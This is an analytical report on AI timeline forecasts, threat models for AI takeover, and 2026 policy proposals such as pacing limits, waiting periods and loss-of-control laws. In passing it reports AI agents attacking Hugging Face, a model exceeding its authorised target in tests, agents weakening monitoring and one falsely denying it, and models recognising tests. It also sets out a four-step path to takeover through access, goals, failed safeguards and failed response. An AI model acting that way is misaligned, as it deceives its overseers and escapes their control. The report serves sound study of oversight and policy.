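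The longest tasks are the least well measured. METR's January set had 31 tasks that it estimated would take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only 5 of them, and it regards any horizon above 16 hours measured with that set as unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that when reviewers checked apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, they rejected at least 16% as illegitimate. The November report includes longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are still estimates.

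### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In the spring wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the best 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos, which was already above the public's median forecast for December and close to the other two. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to the superforecasters' 3.5 in about three weeks. If the working week reported in November is a 50% horizon, the superforecasters' median can be right only if the 80% horizon is less than an eleventh as long.

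The panel's longer forecasts look doubtful as well. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Extending the trend from May puts that date at October 2026 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or February 2027 if it doubles every seven months, so most panellists must have expected growth to slow sharply.

People who study the measure closely also guessed too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. Within two months, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The working week reported in November is about 40 hours, roughly the level the forecast gave a one-in-five chance of exceeding.

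An earlier LEAP forecast proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the jump was less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

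### Benchmarks and ordinary work

All these forecasts concern tasks that a computer can mark. Companies can train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly judge whether an answer is good. METR's November tests included some tasks whose answers are hard to judge. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Still, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. But there are too few of these tasks to support a trend line.

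Ordinary office work also seems to be harder than METR's tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the difference. On tasks from the companies' own work, the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam estimated that the same models' horizons on METR's tasks would be 33 and 41 times as long. He inferred these longer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR did not measure them.

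The gap's effect on dates depends on whether it is stable. If the horizon on real work is always 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, it is five doublings behind. That makes a date about 18 months later if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about three years later if it doubles every seven months. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, the real-work horizon is growing more slowly than METR's trend and the delay is not fixed. Naam's data cover only June to October. Critics object that ECI may be the wrong measure, that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be further ahead.

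### Computing power and prediction markets

Other forecasters estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by gains in software efficiency) a milestone requires and how fast the supply is growing. Suppose an automated researcher needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. If the supply grows tenfold a year, the milestone is three years away, and if it grows fivefold, a little over four. If the requirement is 100,000 times today's level, tenfold growth would take five years to reach it. Chip sales and data-centre plans give some basis for estimating the growth rate, but nobody has a good way of knowing the requirement.

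The AI Futures Project, whose founder Daniel Kokotajlo formerly worked at OpenAI, has tried to get round this by observing how much AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that 20 times as fast would amount to full automation, and that the gain (the multiple minus 1) was doubling every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If AI currently made coding only 1.2 times as fast, the gain would start at 0.2 and the same calculation would give 33 months. Uncertainty about the current speed-up can therefore move the date by a year, even among people who agree on the trend and the target.

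Prediction markets combine the judgements of many people. If a contract pays $1 if AGI exists by 2035, a price of 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 40%. Traders have a reason to correct a price they think is wrong, but a weaker one when their money would be tied up for a decade. Markets also need a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived, and a rule that relies on a few benchmarks may be satisfied years before AI can replace most workers.

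*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and compute-based models both put AGI in the 2030s, and that estimates had moved earlier across every method it examined. This is some evidence that the shift is more than an artefact of one method. However, it is weaker evidence than independent measurements would be, because the forecasters all read the same news about the same models.

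### "AI 2027" and its revisions

A written scenario puts events in order and gives each a date, so its writers have to say how one development leads to another. "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI that fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They have since moved their stated dates later and then earlier again.

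| When | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, the scenario | Coding automation, then superintelligence | During 2027 |
| January 2026 | AI that codes autonomously | Early 2030s |
| January 2026 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace its researchers (Kokotajlo) | Even chance before 2029 |
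| November 2026 | AI that can replace its researchers (all authors) | Probably during 2027 |

The milestones vary in difficulty, and some rows give one person's view, so the table doesn't track a single forecast over time. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not have 2027 as their central estimate even in 2025. He wrote later that their timelines had been longer than that when the scenario came out, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The April dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

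Lifland and Kokotajlo have also checked their scenario against events, which few forecasters do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to 75%.

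The November revision is based instead on work by METR, which spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

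They then used several methods to estimate when AI could replace a company's human researchers. Extending the recent rate of progress in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Keeping only the August model's simulations that matched METR's figure gave February 2027. Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's report about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

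Outsiders can't check much of that data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The acceleration assessment is good evidence that AI research has sped up, but a weaker basis for predicting when it will no longer need people.

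### Three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about timelines to differing views on capability, diffusion and the speed of take-off. Different definitions of AGI explain part of the disagreement, but people in the same organisation who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and human researchers then checked and revised it. The survey dates it gives match those that Grace and colleagues reported. But it explains the late date for full automation of labour by saying that this "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". That explanation is wrong, because the survey told respondents to ignore adoption, and it makes an unexplained inconsistency in their answers look like a sensible distinction between building AI and using it.

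The main disagreement about capability is whether existing methods, with more computing power and training, will be enough for AGI. People who think so will extend METR's trend with some confidence, while those who think judgement requires a new idea will expect the trend to continue on checkable tasks without leading to an automated researcher. The November results fit both views, since time horizons kept growing while the evaluation designs failed.

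Diffusion concerns how quickly a capability changes the world once it exists. A company may take years to reorganise around a system that could already do its accounts, and a hospital may need permission before using one. People who agree on the date of AGI can therefore disagree about its effects. Diffusion matters less in some accounts of losing control, because a misaligned system inside an AI company could cause that loss before other organisations adopt it.

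The disagreement about take-off depends mainly on whether AI that improves AI will make progress faster and faster. If the first round of improvement takes six months and each later round takes 80% as long as the one before, even an unlimited number of rounds would fit into 30 months (6 ÷ 0.2). If each round takes 120% as long, progress slows down instead. Small differences in the strength of this feedback can therefore determine whether superintelligence arrives within a year or two of an automated researcher or decades later.

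Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour means more effective research, and more research produces better AI. METR's findings made the first link look much stronger than he had thought. They changed his view of the second less, because experiments also need computing power, and a shortage of it could still hold back progress later. He therefore now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion in capability will follow.

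### Scoring and reflexivity

Disagreements over these cruxes last partly because few long-range forecasts can be checked yet. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days can soon check whether it rained on about seventy of them. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no comparable record. The short-range results from LEAP and the grades for "AI 2027" are a start, but like the 2022 tournament's scores, they do not show whose long-range estimates of risk to trust.

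AI forecasts can also change what happens, a problem the RAND review calls reflexivity. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that people will lose control of AI by 2030, and alarmed governments introduce measures that cut the risk to 3%. If 2030 then passes safely, critics may call the warning a false alarm, even though it worked. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Investors who hear that AGI is three years away may pay for more data centres, and a company that expects a rival to build it first may cut safety testing.

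Conditional forecasts reduce the problem that a deliberate slowdown could make a forecast wrong. AI Futures now assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so a pause would not prove its forecast wrong. But a pause would also make the forecast impossible to score, because nobody would see what would have happened otherwise. A pair of forecasts, one with a slowdown and one without, would at least show governments how much difference AI Futures thinks their decision would make.

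### From a capability to a loss of control

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several dates that people often treat as one, including the arrival of a capability, the automation of AI research, the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), a visible takeover, and the death of everyone. The point of no return could come before anybody notices it. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

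After AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous, at least four more things generally have to happen before people lose control through a takeover:

- **Access.** The system gets the computers, money, credentials or equipment it needs, because people grant them or because it breaks in.
- **Goals.** It pursues an aim that conflicts with human control, or follows an assigned aim in a way that does.
- **Failed safeguards.** Monitoring, isolation and limits on its permissions do not stop it.
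- **Failed response.** Once people notice, they can't shut it down or recover what they have lost.

These steps can happen before AGI, and some of them did in the attack on Hugging Face. In gradual disempowerment, people would instead hand over access willingly, and the main failure would be political.

Most well-known forecasts stop before these steps or combine them all.

| Forecast | What it dates | Further steps |
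|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from METR's measurements | The length of task AI can complete | None |
| LEAP on AGI | A majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | None |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace human researchers | The authors warn about misalignment but give no date for a loss of control |
| Amodei | A swarm capable of seizing the internet | Assumes that misalignment stays as bad as in July |
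| Christiano, as Mowshowitz reports | A potential AI takeover within 6–12 months | Reaches a takeover, but as a possibility |
| LEAP on catastrophe | The death of more than 10% of humanity | Includes every step without separating them |

Readers of news reports can easily miss the omission. The Irish Examiner's headline in January was about a delay to the "possible destruction of humanity", but the article says the revised forecast includes no date for that.

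Two people can agree on when a capability will arrive and still disagree greatly about the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that both see a 60% chance of an automated AI researcher by the end of 2027. One gives each of the four further steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and gets about 4% for the whole sequence. The other gives each step 80% and gets about 25%. Better measurements of time horizons therefore can't settle the dispute alone. Neither percentage tells us when control would be lost, because the sequence might take months or decades.

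The results of autumn 2026 are a good reason to distrust late dates for the automation of coding and mathematics. They are less direct evidence about the dates near 2050 that surveys and LEAP gave for broader kinds of AI, because those milestones include work that the latest models still don't do well enough. People who chose such a date because they expected progress on checkable tasks to slow should now choose an earlier one, but those who doubted that AI would acquire judgement have less reason to change theirs.

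The autumn results on danger are mixed, because a more capable model does not always behave worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, that gives agents a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. This might be partly because GPT-6 Astra can recognise tests, and OpenAI shelved the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it behaved badly. A capability trend line would have risen across all three models without showing these changes in behaviour.

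## Policy proposals and the conditions they depend on

Anyone who wants to limit AI has to decide whether to limit capability or behaviour, and how to measure whichever they choose. People who believe the risk of losing control is real published several plans in 2025 and 2026. Each plan depends on conditions that its backers seldom state, such as enough time to pass a law or a way for rival companies to check on each other.

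### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a thirty-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and tens of thousands of other people signed it, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

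Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both support the proposed ban on it, as long as they agree that a system far beyond human ability would be dangerous whoever built it. But the ban would do little about slower catastrophes, in which AI well short of superintelligence replaces people's work or weakens institutions.

The condition for lifting the ban may be impossible to meet. Experts remained far apart after four months of argument in the 2022 tournament and after three rounds of the Delphi study, so a ban that sounds temporary could become permanent. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. On that view, developers should have to prove that their systems are safe, however long it takes. The statement also doesn't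 specify who would enforce the ban or how to recognise a system that is about to break it, so a company that improves its models in small steps might not know which step was forbidden.

### Tools for slowing down later

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees dated 28 July 2026, asked for much less. It called on the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, if that became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that it was for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

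The letter presupposes that automated AI research could outrun human oversight, and that there is still time to build the tools. Its signatories also explain why companies can't simply slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by carrying on, because it would lose customers if it slowed down while its rivals carried on, and it can take the lead if they slow down. This is true even if every company would prefer that they all slowed down together. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

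A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties can verify. Verification is the hard part, because an inspector would have to see how a company trains its models, which is among its most valuable secrets. The letter calls for this agreement in addition to government action, on the grounds that AI will probably advance faster than legislation.

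### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines legislation that would require the companies building the most advanced models to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, although in June two Anthropic executives had called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

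The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build stronger models without human involvement. It gives people time to find a hidden fault in a new model before the model can pass it on. In 2026, Anthropic published its first account of its models' break-ins on 30 July and withdrew the account's central judgement in September. A wait of 60 to 90 days might have been long enough to correct that mistake, but it would have been too short to find the January incident that Anthropic discovered only in August.

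Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days for itself, Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network). If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9% in 14 days, 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90 days. The longer wait is therefore a real sacrifice, but it wouldn't stop progress, since the company could keep using its older models for research.

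Officials with the power to block training would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. They would rely on tests of its predecessors, on the company's plans and on forecasts, but the July attack surprised even the company that had built the agents.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies get the government to write or apply rules in their favour. The charge is plausible because Anthropic can pay for outside testing and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. When Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which exempts companies with annual revenue below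 $500 million from its main requirements.

That reply deals with start-ups but not with large rivals. Still, a waiting period would first affect the companies with the strongest models, in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would be an odd way for Anthropic to protect its lead. Sacks's suspicion fits OpenAI's June policy framework better. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers found that OpenAI had specified preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, far more fully than its measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposals. But even a self-serving rule might reduce the risk, so critics still have to show that a waiting period wouldn't.

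### Limits on superintelligence and the Manchester Compact

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal the same day Amodei published his. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

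They argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Their proposal depends on superintelligence being close enough to need limits now, but also on progress being gradual enough for companies to stop at each limit. Soares expects abilities to leap ahead just as control methods fail, and such a leap could carry a model past several limits during one training run.

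As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Like the Future of Life Institute, they would make progress conditional on evidence of safety. But the institute would forbid superintelligence until that evidence exists, whereas OpenAI would keep building up to an agreed limit.

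On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that Britain use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction.

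Burnham and Amodei fear the same mechanism, but the compact would work through governments and would probably take longer. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will probably be able to replace AI companies' human researchers during 2027, while the G20 is still negotiating. Governments may readily accept "human oversight" as a principle for the same reason so many people signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. Disclosure of incidents is more concrete and is useful under almost any theory of what will go wrong.

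### The dispute over perplexity

Altman and Brockman also suggested using perplexity to measure progress towards a limit, as their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI owes most of its intelligence to its ability to predict text, and that companies should therefore compare models by their perplexity.

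A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A model that gives each token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. So does a model that gives half of the tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/32, because the average is over logarithms. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

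OpenAI tests its models on some of its own source code, which it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2), but doesn't know what they will be. Because the differences compound with each token, a fall from 0.99 to 0.69 multiplies the probability a model gives to the correct text of a 100-token passage by about ten trillion.

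Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until people had got better at understanding and monitoring AI, for example by developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

The negotiators would have to choose the limit carefully. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the earlier rate but takes about seven weeks at the current rate, so a limit that is wrong by just 0.01 would now take effect more than three weeks too early or too late. The acceleration is a little uncertain. Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity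 As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is a measurement error but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's pretraining losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but gives three reasons why loss would make a poor limit.

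The first is that pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns later, during reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models on an overall capability score from Anthropic. The figures come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
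| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |

A limit between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training code and data.

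The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for rewards, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a badly chosen speed limit could make AI less safe.

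Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 4,096. A model that divides the sentence into four tokens has a perplexity of 8 (the fourth root of 4,096), while one that divides it into six has a perplexity of 4. They predict the sentence equally well, but a limit of 5 would stop only the second. This matters for OpenAI's proposal because Anthropic uses more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy. They are probably right, since researchers can calculate the loss per character instead.

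Perplexity seems less suited to measuring the gap between AI and people, which Altman and Brockman want to limit. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models of the time beat people at this task, although people were far better at most useful work. A perplexity score can show that one model is ahead of another, but not how far either is ahead of a human engineer.

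Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the omission of later training. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures also have problems. A model that recognises tests could hide its ability to evade monitoring. METR estimated that research at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, so if the limit were a doubling of speed, Anthropic could be well below it or well past it.

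Other people who want a slowdown disagree about what to limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on computing power or, failing that, delays before deployment. A member of METR's staff, speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks a limit based on perplexity would be much better than one based on computing power alone, because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Davidmanheim would stop all training until the companies agree on rules.

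They all want to slow AI down before people lose control of it, and none of them argues that a limit on pretraining loss alone would be enough. They disagree about measures partly because they worry about different dangers. Pachocki wants to stop before monitoring fails and go further only if monitoring improves. Kaplan worries mainly about AI improving itself without human oversight, so the measures have to include the speed of AI research. Stein-Perlman worries that if a limit covers only finished models, research discoveries will accumulate and allow a sudden jump when somebody steals them or breaks the rules.

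Larsen and colleagues share that last worry and think reinforcement learning alone could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still accept a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because the limit would gain time and the companies could improve it later. This is sensible, provided the first version doesn't make a better one harder to pass.

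### Which measures suit which mechanisms

The same measure can be strong against one route to catastrophe and nearly useless against another.

| Mechanism | Testing before release | Waiting periods and capability limits | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system quickly takes over | May catch it, unless the model recognises the test | Buy time to find faults | Works only before the system spreads |
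| Competing firms automate until nobody directs them | Does little, since every product may pass | Slow the process if all competitors comply | Is costly, because people depend on the firms |
| People gradually lose influence as AI replaces them | Does little, since a safe product can still replace workers | Buy time for political change | Does nothing, since there is no single incident to stop |
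| Smaller harms accumulate | Catches some, such as help with weapons | Do little about models already in use | Limits the damage from some shocks |

Testing before release also has a gap where it is most useful, because a company can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports, and the November model scored well above anything the company had released. Amodei's waiting period does cover internal use, at least for building the next model.

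Few of the proposals do much for people who gradually lose influence. In June, Anthropic suggested capital accounts and wage insurance to soften AI's economic effects, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These could keep people out of poverty but wouldn't necessarily give them any say over companies and governments that no longer needed their labour. For accumulating harms, the framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month includes investment in making biological attacks and cyberattacks harder to carry out, which would help whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent.

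### Loss of control in law

A law on loss of control needs a definition that a company's lawyers can apply to a particular incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules elsewhere, finds that governments disagree on key definitions and that such details have often held up legislation. California and the European Union both regulate loss of control, but their rules cover different events.

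California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, doesn't define "loss of control". It lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as a critical safety incident. Developers must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will evade the control of its developer or user and contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage.

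The first of these provisions depends on injury, which is a poor test of whether anyone is in control. If an agent copied itself beyond anyone's reach, the provision wouldn't apply until someone got hurt. Yet a factory system that malfunctioned, injured one worker and then shut down normally might have to be reported. The deception provision comes closer to covering the cases OpenAI described in October, when agents weakened the company's monitoring and one falsely denied it, but a lawyer could still dispute whether their conduct materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

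The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, defines loss of control more broadly, as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require any injury, and the word "reliably" means that it includes partial loss of control. The possible sources of the risk that the code lists, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and AI that improves AI, all concern a model's own behaviour, so the definition would not cover a society that gave up its influence to obedient machines.

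The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk of losing control, using a shared definition, and each must decide in advance how much of that risk it will accept. They must also report serious incidents. For example, they have five days to report a serious security breach after learning of it, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

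Both laws use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models to cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and often far less, 机器之心 reports. Unless later training raised their totals above the threshold, some of the most capable models may not count as frontier models in California. The lower European threshold leaves more room for gains in efficiency, but any fixed threshold will cover less of the danger as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

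### Emergency plans

If prevention fails, somebody has to notice, tell the right people and stop the system. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) calls these stages detection, escalation and containment, and recommends that governments and developers agree beforehand on what counts as a loss of control and how to report warning signs.

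In 2026 the first two stages often failed. OpenAI's monitoring system was not running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Australia's government did not learn of the June breach of its Medicare portal until September. Legal deadlines would help with delays of that length but not with a fast attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated for five days, and a company that found out at the end of that time would have had five more days under the EU code to report a serious breach.

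Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers what governments could do about a hostile system that had already spread around the world. They could explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI that hunts the rogue system or competes with it for computers. The paper concludes that existing tools may not be effective. The first two options would also wreck power, communications or hospitals, and the third would work only if people could control the new AI better than they controlled the rogue one.

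Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, concentrates on preventing such an emergency. Its *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades incidents by their severity and how hard they are to end. A deviation does limited damage, a bounded loss of control does grave damage but people can eventually end it, and a strict loss of control is one they can't end. Apollo argues that developers can't yet reliably measure or change a model's tendencies, but operators can already choose where they use a model, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. They can combine these restrictions with threat modelling, monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures.

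A hospital, for instance, could let an AI agent schedule appointments but keep it away from drug pumps and from the passwords for other systems. The hospital wouldn't need to know when AGI will arrive or why models misbehave. The restriction would make the agent less convenient to use, though, and as agents improve, hospitals and companies that refuse them access will face growing pressure from competitors that don't.

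## Arguments about acting without an agreed forecast

A ban or a waiting period is much more burdensome than limiting what a hospital's AI agent can access, and people who want one often support it by citing a probability of human extinction. Experts' estimates of that probability can differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so it is fair to ask whether these estimates can justify any policy.

### Why the probabilities may not count

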